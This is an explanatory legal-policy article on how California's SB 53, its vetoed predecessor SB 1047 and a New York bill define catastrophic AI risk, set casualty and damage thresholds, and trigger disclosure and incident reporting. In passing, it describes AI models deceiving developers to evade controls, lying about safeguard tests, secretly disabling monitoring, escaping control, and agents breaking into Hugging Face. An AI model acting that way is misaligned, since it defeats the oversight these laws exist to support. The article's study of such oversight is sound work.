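# How Frontier AI Laws Define Catastrophic Risk, and What Developers Must Disclose as a Result

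## Why a disclosure law needs a definition of harm

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office about the dangers of those models. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that share much of its wording. SB 53 lets each developer choose how to manage risk, but requires it to describe its methods and report certain events.

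If a tester finds that an unreleased model has lied about what it did, or has become much better at breaking into computer networks, the company often doesn't have to tell anyone outside. A September 2026 explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Other rules address harm to investors, people whose data leaked, or misled customers, and a model that deceives its testers may cause none of these harms. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

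*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the usual rationale for disclosure requirements in frontier AI laws: companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and may be reluctant to share what they learn from serious events. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence in the meantime.

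If a law required disclosure of "anything worrying," a developer would not know when the duty began, and a court could not judge whether the developer had broken it. This matters in California, where the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. The definition of harm is especially important there because SB 53 sets no particular standards for the published disclosures, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. Developers have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, so the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which risks the explanation must cover.

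### Which companies, and which harms

Whether a law applies to a company is a separate question from which harms the company must then discuss, but the two are easy to confuse.

Under the state laws, a company's duties depend on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 also counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers.

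Neither test measures danger, so a company that trains an unusually hazardous model with less computing power has no duties under these rules. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation, but it wished to avoid burdening those companies. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

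For a company that meets the tests, there are five kinds of disclosure:

- a published framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk;
- a report at release, which a frontier developer publishes with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- an incident report, which a frontier developer sends to the state after certain events;
- a periodic summary on internal use, in which a large frontier developer tells the state what it has found about the risks of using its own models inside the company;
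- protected disclosure by employees, who may take certain concerns to the authorities or to managers without retaliation.

The public can read the first two. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state through a confidential portal. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes the portal.

The definition of harm affects all five, including whistleblower protection, which looks most like employment law. SB 53's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which are the events a developer must report. It protects them when they speak about a serious public danger arising from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that these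 limits set a high bar and leave out contractors, consultants and most other staff. General whistleblower law still applies to employees outside the special protection, so the definition narrows only the added protection.

### The parts of a harm definition

The most visible part of a definition of harm is the severity threshold, the number of casualties or amount of damage that a harm must exceed. In California, a harm is severe enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures are easy to apply once the facts are known, but they leave out many harms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below both figures. The paper contrasts California's figures with the EU's rules on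 digital failures at financial firms, known as DORA, which use several lower thresholds side by side, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

A harm qualifies only if it is severe enough and arises through a listed pathway, meaning a kind of model conduct that the law names. California's list covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of the developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the pathways as alternatives to the casualty and damage figures, but the statute requires both. If a model gave bad medical advice and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough, but the harm would probably fall outside the list.

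The definitions also specify the causal link required between the model and the harm. SB 53 requires only that the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm, which leaves room for other causes. The version of New York's law awaiting the governor's signature in 2025 was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor", and the harm had to be one that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

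The two texts also differed on likelihood. California's covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, while New York's covered harm that was a "probable consequence". Neither sets a numerical threshold, but on an ordinary reading a one-in-fifty chance of a disaster could be material and would not be probable. A developer could therefore have to assess that risk under California's wording but not under New York's.

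The definition also has a single-incident rule, which requires the casualties or damage to come from one incident. Gomez and colleagues argue that this hides harm that builds up. Their example is the wave of sexualized deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, though no single image looks like a catastrophe. DORA, by comparison, makes financial firms add together related incidents that share a root cause. The single-incident rule can also be hard to apply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

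Finally, the definitions exclude some risks. California's, for example, leaves out risks from information that people could readily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

### One case, several definitions

Suppose a law requires a developer to report any single incident in which its model carries out a cyberattack without human supervision and materially contributes to more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer leaves an unreleased model running overnight with nobody watching, and the model breaks into a port operator's network and wrecks cranes and stored data worth $1.2 billion. The developer must report the incident. Changing one fact at a time shows how much that duty depends on each part of the definition.

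| Part of the definition | Change | Why the duty disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | The law sets the figure at $2 billion | The loss is too small |
| Listed pathway | The law lists only help with weapons | A cyberattack is not on the list |
| Causal link | The law requires the model to be the main cause, and investigators trace most of the loss to the port's faulty safety systems | The model only contributed |
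| Single-incident rule | The model attacks three ports on three separate nights, and each loses $400 million | No single attack passes $1 billion |
| Exclusions | The law exempts lawful federal activity, and the model was doing lawful work for a federal agency | The exemption applies |

The damage is $1.2 billion in every row. The table omits likelihood because likelihood matters before anything has gone wrong, when the developer decides which dangers to assess and describe.

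### Risks and incidents

The framework, the release report and the internal-use summary all cover risks, which are events that might happen and which the developer assesses beforehand. The incident report covers events that have already happened. Employees may raise either a risk or an incident.

A developer may describe a risk for years without an incident, or have an incident of a kind it never assessed. California's law still links risk assessment to incident reporting, because two of its four categories of critical safety incident refer to catastrophic risk. Changing the definition of catastrophic risk would therefore change both what developers assess and what they report.

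*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four parts: the body that receives the report, the trigger, the deadline, and the consequence of not reporting. The definition of harm is part of the trigger, and unless the trigger occurs, the deadline and the penalty never apply.

A realized-harm trigger requires a developer to report only after injury or damage, while a pre-harm trigger requires a report once there is a warning sign. The law in the port case has a realized-harm trigger, so the developer would have had nothing to report if an engineer had noticed the intrusion and cut the model off before it did any damage. A pre-harm trigger could have covered the break-in itself.

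Sidhu and colleagues find the same divide across the field. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred. By Arnold and Llerena's count, three of the four incident categories in California's law require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, under certain conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

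The argument for pre-harm triggers is that a developer may observe its model helping someone with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model, and never learn what happened next. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and where nobody can see both the warning sign and the result. Public health has worked this way for years. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a single case of smallpox requires notification. Three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, require no harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

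How well this would work for AI is less certain. Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-part test with pre-harm triggers and a provision for near misses, then applied it on paper to ten incidents. The test covered most of them but excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had chosen as an example of a near miss. The exercise shows how a definition sorts events, but they judged only ten cases and did so themselves, so it doesn't show how companies and officials would use the definition under pressure.

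Warning signs are also often ambiguous when they appear. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may need to investigate before it knows whether a model was really deceptive or whether an event signals greater danger, and that incident reports are meant to produce this kind of information. If the reporting trigger depends on such findings, a developer may have no clear duty to report when a report would help most. A looser trigger avoids this problem but leads to more reports about events that turn out to be harmless.

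Most of the dispute over these laws is about where to strike that balance. Some critics complain that a narrow definition lets developers stay silent until the harm is so large that everyone already knows about it. Others complain that a broad definition creates work for developers and officials without producing useful information. California may soon revisit the question. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18, 2026 include wider incident reporting.

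## How California arrived at 50 people and $1 billion

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The legislature passed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 1047 set its severity thresholds at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set them at 100 people or $1 billion, and by September the number of people had been lowered to 50, with the dollar figure unchanged.

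### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", mainly those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the means to shut these models down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The definition of critical harm would therefore have affected which models they could release as well as what they had to report.

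In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a harm was critical if a covered model caused or "materially enabled" it and it was one of the following:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
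- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The bill never defined "mass casualties", so a developer whose model had helped someone poison 30 people would have had to guess whether that qualified. The dollar figure was exact, and the state would have adjusted it for inflation every year from 2026. But it didn't apply to weapons, so a chemical release that ruined $2 billion of farmland and hurt almost nobody could have counted only under the last item.

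That last item was a catch-all for harms as severe as the listed ones but caused in some other way. It might have covered the example of 60 patients who die after a model gives bad medical advice, which probably falls outside SB 53. But a developer cannot know beforehand which harms a court will find comparable.

The bill also had exclusions, two of which reappeared in SB 53. One was for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The other was for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

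The thresholds of mass casualties and $500 million predate the term "critical harm". An earlier draft listed them under "hazardous capability", according to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee. That draft counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", an idea that returned in 2025.

SB 1047 used a separate term, "artificial intelligence safety incident", for the events a developer had to report. It meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of four ways: a model acts on its own and not at a user's request; someone steals, leaks or gains unauthorized access to its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model); important controls fail; or someone uses the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm. The developer had to tell the attorney general within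 72 hours of learning of the incident or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

This trigger applied before any harm occurred, so some people have since claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach of 2026. If a thief copied the weights of a covered model, the developer could not have waited to see whether anyone got hurt. It could still have argued that the theft had not "demonstrably" raised the risk of a disaster, since an increase is hard to prove when nobody knows who the thief is.

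### The objections and the veto

Only some of the criticism of SB 1047 was about the definition of harm. Eight California members of Congress wrote a letter opposing the bill and called the risks it addressed "hypothetical". This was an objection to the definition, because the pathways it listed determined which risks the bill covered. Wiener told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that the question was whether large models should make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. His answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because people can be trying to build chemical weapons while the contribution of AI models to their efforts remains hypothetical.

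Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman, criticized the bill, saying it could harm innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). She objected to the burden of the whole bill, so her criticism would have applied under almost any definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The penalty for such a violation would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, that is up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one,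 in addition to any damages. When the legislature considered SB 53 the following year, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups told Wiener that they appreciated its different approach to liability.

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted a law that drew on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

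Changing the $500 million figure or the meaning of mass casualties would not have resolved any of these complaints. SB 53 didn't resolve the main one either. It kept the 10^26 test and later added a revenue test, and the trade groups quoted the veto message back to Wiener for that reason. But SB 53 left out the ban on risky releases, the mandatory shutdown capability and the liability for harm, and Newsom signed it. This suggests that how burdensome the duties were mattered more to him than his message implies, although by then he also had the expert report he had asked for.

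### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length in its July analysis of SB 53 and presented the bill as a way to carry out the report's recommendations.

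The working group wanted developers to disclose the risks of their models, what they were doing about those risks, and how the two related. It cited the tobacco industry to show why outsiders need to see a company's internal research. It also wanted oversight of models that a company was still testing or using internally, since a capable model might learn to deceive its developer before anyone outside had access to it. It was more cautious about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, and advised developers to warn whoever could fix a flaw before publishing it.

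The group recommended mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It cited other fields in which governments collect reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses. A near miss causes no harm, so a system built on that example would need rules that trigger a report before harm occurs.

The group also advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. A cyberattack that used a model and did $2 billion in damage would pass any severity threshold in these bills, but the model would have added no marginal risk if the criminals could have carried out the same attack just as easily without it.

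The committee argued that SB 53's pathways met the marginal-risk test because each had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. Its evidence on biological weapons included a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialized training used chatbots to look for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had four candidates and detailed protocols for making them. The committee reported no comparison with students who had only a search engine, so the exercise doesn't show how much the chatbots added.

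None of the passages that the committee quoted from the report proposes a number of casualties or an amount of damage.

### The drafts of July and September 2025

The committee analyzed SB 53 twice, on July 16 and September 11, and the bill changed a great deal in between. The July amendments mostly strengthened it. Wiener agreed to require annual outside audits from 2030 and to require developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model has become dangerous. The committee had noticed that Google and OpenAI already disclosed such thresholds. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Under the July amendments, the first time a model reached one of its developer's thresholds would have counted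 as a critical safety incident, reportable to the attorney general.

Most of this was gone by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". It did not say which opponent had requested each change, but both analyses reprint opponents' letters, and many of the changes match requests in the July letters. The last column of the table is based on that comparison.

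| Provision | Draft of July 8 | Draft of September 5 | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people | More than 50 people | Nobody, in the letters |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in property; lost share value doesn't count | Nobody, in the letters |
| Single-incident rule | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" | Chamber of Commerce and trade groups |
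| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight | Same groups, who objected to "assist" |
| "Dangerous capability" | A separate definition | Part of "catastrophic risk" | Same groups |
| Exclusions | None | Publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, software combinations to which the model did not materially contribute | Same groups |
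| Power to redefine covered developers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology | Same groups, who opposed the attorney general's power |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Nobody in these terms |

In their July letter, the trade groups said the terms "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" were confusing because they overlapped. They wanted the bill to unify its terms and follow the working group's marginal-risk standard. They also wanted the definition to exclude several things, including publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", presumably a mistake for federal operations. The bill later excluded all three. The groups also asked to remove blackmail, theft by deception and cyber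 threats, but the September draft still covered extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

Two of the changes made when one definition was folded into another narrowed what was covered. The July definition would have included an attack on a power company in which a hacker directed a model step by step, because the model assisted, but the September version excluded it because a human was in charge. The single-incident rule was also shortened. Three attacks on three ports, each costing $400 million, could have counted together in July as a scheme or course of conduct, but no longer could by September.

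The trade groups also objected to the attorney general's power. They argued that an official without subject expertise should not have "unfettered" authority to decide who was subject to the law, and they suggested yearly review by a legislative committee as one alternative. The Department of Technology's recommendations are a similar compromise, since only the legislature can act on them. Under both drafts, the attorney general had no power over the definition of harm, so changing the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion would have taken a new bill.

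The changes to incident reporting are harder to trace. The trade groups wanted Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers". The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, objected that companies could be investigated over what a model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done". In their letters, neither the trade groups nor the Chamber asked the state to wait for a death or injury, but the amended bill made stolen weights reportable only after one had occurred. Loss of control over a model had required actual harm from the start, and in September property damage alone stopped counting. The requirement to report reaching a capability threshold was dropped. Three of the four remaining categories now required harm first, but the committee's September analysis still described the aim of reporting as catching potential harms before they became catastrophes, in the same words it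 had used in July.

Deception was the exception, a category that Senator Scott Wiener's office called a world first in its press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. In the release's example, a developer runs a routine test of the controls that stop a model from helping with a bioweapon, and catches the model lying about how well they work. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of catastrophic harm. That condition was also new in September. In July, any deception aimed at getting around the developer's controls had counted, as long as it happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

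Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the September version and told the committee that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies acknowledged improvements but still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

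### No recorded reason for the numbers

Neither committee analysis explains why the legislature settled on 50 people or $1 billion. The July analysis comes closest, saying that a "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations", but it was referring to 100 people. In the same analysis, the committee explained its amendments, such as the audits and the revenue test, over several pages. The change from 100 to 50 appears only in the amended bill, without comment.

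The change is also odd because it broadened the definition when the Chamber of Progress was already calling it "overly expansive" and the trade groups were calling it overbroad. An attack that killed 70 people would have met the September draft's definition but not the July 8 draft's. Almost every other change narrowed the definition, so the lower number may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, but their letter in the July analysis doesn't mention it.

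The dollar threshold, by contrast, rose from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion. SB 53 also lost the yearly adjustment for inflation, so the threshold's real value will slowly fall. The final figures imply that one death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in damage, up from $10 million in the July 8 draft. Nothing in either analysis suggests that anyone based the figures on such a ratio or on data from past disasters.

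Other committees, including Assembly Judiciary, also examined the bill, and an explanation may exist in their papers or in private negotiations. Judging from these two analyses, the numbers look like a rough agreement about what counts as very bad. That may be good enough, since the line has to fall somewhere. But it leaves developers and courts with no stated purpose for the figure to help them decide a borderline case, such as one where 49 people are seriously injured and two more have injuries that may or may not be serious.

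## California's SB 53: the definition and the duties that depend on it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a chapter on frontier AI to the state's Business and Professions Code and a shorter one on whistleblowers to its Labor Code. The law took effect in January 2026. Section 22757.11 of the frontier AI chapter defines catastrophic risk, and most of the chapter's duties refer to that definition.

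In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is "foreseeable and material";
- the developer would "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model;
- the harm either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property;
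- the harm arises from a single incident;
- in that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

### The definition clause by clause

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", or specify a probability. On an ordinary reading, a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could have expected it, and material if it is large enough to matter. But "large enough" could refer to the chance of the harm, its size, or both. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an attack that kills 60 people at 1 in 50, and the chance of a pandemic that kills a million at 1 in 100,000. Under the statute, the developer could defend looking only at probability, in which case it would focus on the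 attack and might dismiss the pandemic as too unlikely. It could also defend multiplying probability by deaths, which would put the pandemic first, with 10 expected deaths compared with 1.2 for the attack.

The list of developer activities includes much that happens before release. Storage is on the list, so a company that keeps a model's weights on a poorly protected server may be creating a catastrophic risk without running the model. However, the incident must involve a frontier model, meaning one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through a training run is already a frontier developer if it intends to use that much computing power, but the half-trained model may not be a frontier model yet.

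The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) paraphrases the statute's "materially contribute" as "could cause." Suppose a model supplies one difficult step in making a biological weapon and a trained biologist does the rest. The developer could argue under Goodwin's wording that the biologist caused the deaths, but that argument fails under the statute's wording if the step was important.

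Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together toward the threshold of "more than 50 people", so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. The statute has no rule for adding casualties to property damage, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither threshold. It also does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a chemical release that sent 200 people to hospital for a night would qualify.

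Property can be "tangible or intangible", so deleted data and stolen trade secrets can count, just as wrecked machinery can. The statute provides no method for valuing them. It is also unclear whether a company that loses $1 billion in sales during an outage has lost property, because it never had the money. Section 22757.16 settles only one such question, by excluding any loss of equity value.

The weapons pathway covers a model that helps a human attacker, but the pathway for cyberattacks and crimes applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Helping someone attack a hospital's computers therefore doesn't count, even though helping someone release a nerve agent can. The crimes covered are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense. Because arson is not included, if an unsupervised model burned down an empty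 $2 billion refinery using controls it had permission to operate, the fire would fit the definition only if the model had also evaded its developer's or user's control.

Like the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, three other sources miss that a harm must both be severe enough and arise through one of the pathways. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the casualty and damage figures and expert-level assistance in separate bullet points, as if either were enough. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* and Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, give the figures without the pathways. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* correctly ties the figures to a single incident of weapons help, autonomous crime or loss of control.

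These mistakes would change what a developer has to assess. Under Wharton's version, a developer would have to assess expert-level weapons help even if it could injure only one person. Under the CalMatters version, it would have to assess any use of a model that might kill more than 50 people, including bad medical advice.

The words "arising from a single incident" come right after the words about property, so a lawyer could argue that the single-incident rule and the pathways limit only property damage, and that more than 50 deaths count however they happen. This reading is strained, since the list of pathways begins with weapons whose main purpose is to kill people.

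The exclusions narrow the definition further. The exclusion for public information applies if a "substantially similar" version is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot's answers by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones. It also covers only information, so it would not excuse a cyberattack that the model carried out itself. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from hundreds of published papers into one working protocol, which is much of what an expert does, because the protocol itself may not be public.

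The definition excludes lawful federal activity, and a separate provision makes the act inapplicable where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems to add little, because the main definition already requires that the developer's activity materially contribute.

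### Five cases

The table applies the definition to five invented cases. In each one, the developer could have foreseen the harm and materially contributed to it.

| Case | Severe enough? | Listed pathway? | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, which injures 60 people | Yes, if more than 50 of the injuries are serious | Yes | Probably |
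| A model gives the same help, and the weapon injures 45 people | No | Yes | No |
| A hacker directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | Yes | No, because a human is in charge | No |
| An unsupervised model commits many small thefts that add up to $1.5 billion | Only if the thefts are a single incident | Yes | Unclear |
| News of a model's behavior takes $3 billion off a company's share value | No, because lost equity value does not count | Depends on what the model did | No |

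A chemical attack that injures 60 people falls outside the definition if no more than 50 of the injuries are serious, or if the attacker could have found much the same instructions in a library. An attack that injures 45 people also falls outside it when judged by its result, but a developer assessing the risk beforehand cannot know how many people an attacker will reach. If the same weapon could foreseeably have injured 200 people, the developer should have treated it as a catastrophic risk, even though only 45 were hurt.

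The hacker's case depends largely on what "directs" means. If the hacker approves each step, a human is plainly supervising the model. If the hacker types "get me into this bank" and leaves it unattended, a court might find no meaningful supervision of the attack that follows. The statute does not specify how closely a person must watch, or whether supervision by an attacker counts in the same way as supervision by the developer. The attorney general might also argue, under the loss-of-control pathway, that a model that ignores its safety training has evaded its developer's control. That argument is doubtful if the hacker tricked the model and it then did exactly what the hacker asked.

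The thefts are the hardest to classify as one incident or many. If a model uses one flaw in one bank's software to empty a million accounts in an hour, the thefts look like a single incident, but they don't if it defrauds a million unrelated people over a year, using a different story each time. The statute has no test based on time, cause or victim for the cases in between. The legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft, and a developer would cite that as evidence that separate thefts should not be counted together.

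The fall in share value is the clearest of the five, but the rule excludes only the loss of equity value, not the event that caused it. If shares fell by $3 billion because an unsupervised model had destroyed $1.2 billion worth of a company's data, the destroyed data would still count. The rule also mentions only equity, so it is debatable whether a fall in the value of bonds or digital tokens counts.

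### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The statute uses the term "catastrophic risk" in four of them: the developer's capability thresholds, the measures it applies in response, assessment by third parties, and risks from internal use. The other six are standards, deployment decisions, updates, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and internal governance. These six depend on the definition less directly, through the statute's definition of the whole framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

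The statute requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but it sets no values for those thresholds. The legal definition determines which dangers the thresholds must address, and the developer decides how capable a model must be before the developer takes action. Two companies could set very different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply.

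A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes and can face a penalty if it doesn't, so making precise promises creates more legal risk than making vague ones. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the changed version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification, and the statute doesn't test whether the justification is good.

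Some frameworks may also cover dangers outside the definition, and it is unclear whether a company must legally keep its promises about those dangers. The attorney general could argue that "its own frontier AI framework" means the whole published document. The company could respond that passages about other harms are not part of a framework as the statute defines the term.

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns catastrophic risk. Languages and types of output are the closest the statutory list comes to information about the model's capabilities, although the law firm O'Melveny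 describes the report as including such information. Only a large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a longer document, such as the system card that many developers already publish with a new model.

A large developer's tests might show that a new model is very good at manipulating lonely people into handing over their savings. If a human scammer is in control, or if the losses could not plausibly exceed $1 billion in one incident, the finding does not concern catastrophic risk and the developer can leave it out of its transparency report. The law also defines "deploy" narrowly. It means making a model available to third parties, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company that uses a model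 only for its own research does not have to publish a transparency report.

The law also bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The first ban covers only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so it would not cover a false claim that a model never gives harmful medical advice, though consumer protection law might.

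Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A published document can therefore disclose that an assessment exists but omit its findings.

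### Internal use and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer must regularly send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. National Law Review gives the interval as three months. The statute also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing, and does not require the office's agreement.

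The word "any" may weaken this duty, because the provision requires a summary of assessments that exist but doesn't itself require the developer to carry one out. The requirement to assess has to come from the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a model secretly disables monitoring on a company's servers, the developer must decide whether this could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If it reasonably decides that it could not, the summary doesn't have to include an assessment of the problem.

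The Labor Code chapter's definitions are slightly broader. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures and pathways but refers to a "foundation model", which has no minimum computing power. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models. In FindLaw's copy of the chapter, the definition of a critical safety incident is also broader, because theft of model weights counts if it leads to property damage, even if nobody gets hurt. This may increase the number of protected employees, because protection depends on whether an employee's job involves the risk of such incidents. It does not add to what the developer must report.

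The protection also covers reports that the company has violated the frontier AI chapter, so employees can avoid some of the difficulty of the definition. An employee with "reasonable cause" to believe that the company ignored its own framework does not have to show that anyone was in danger.

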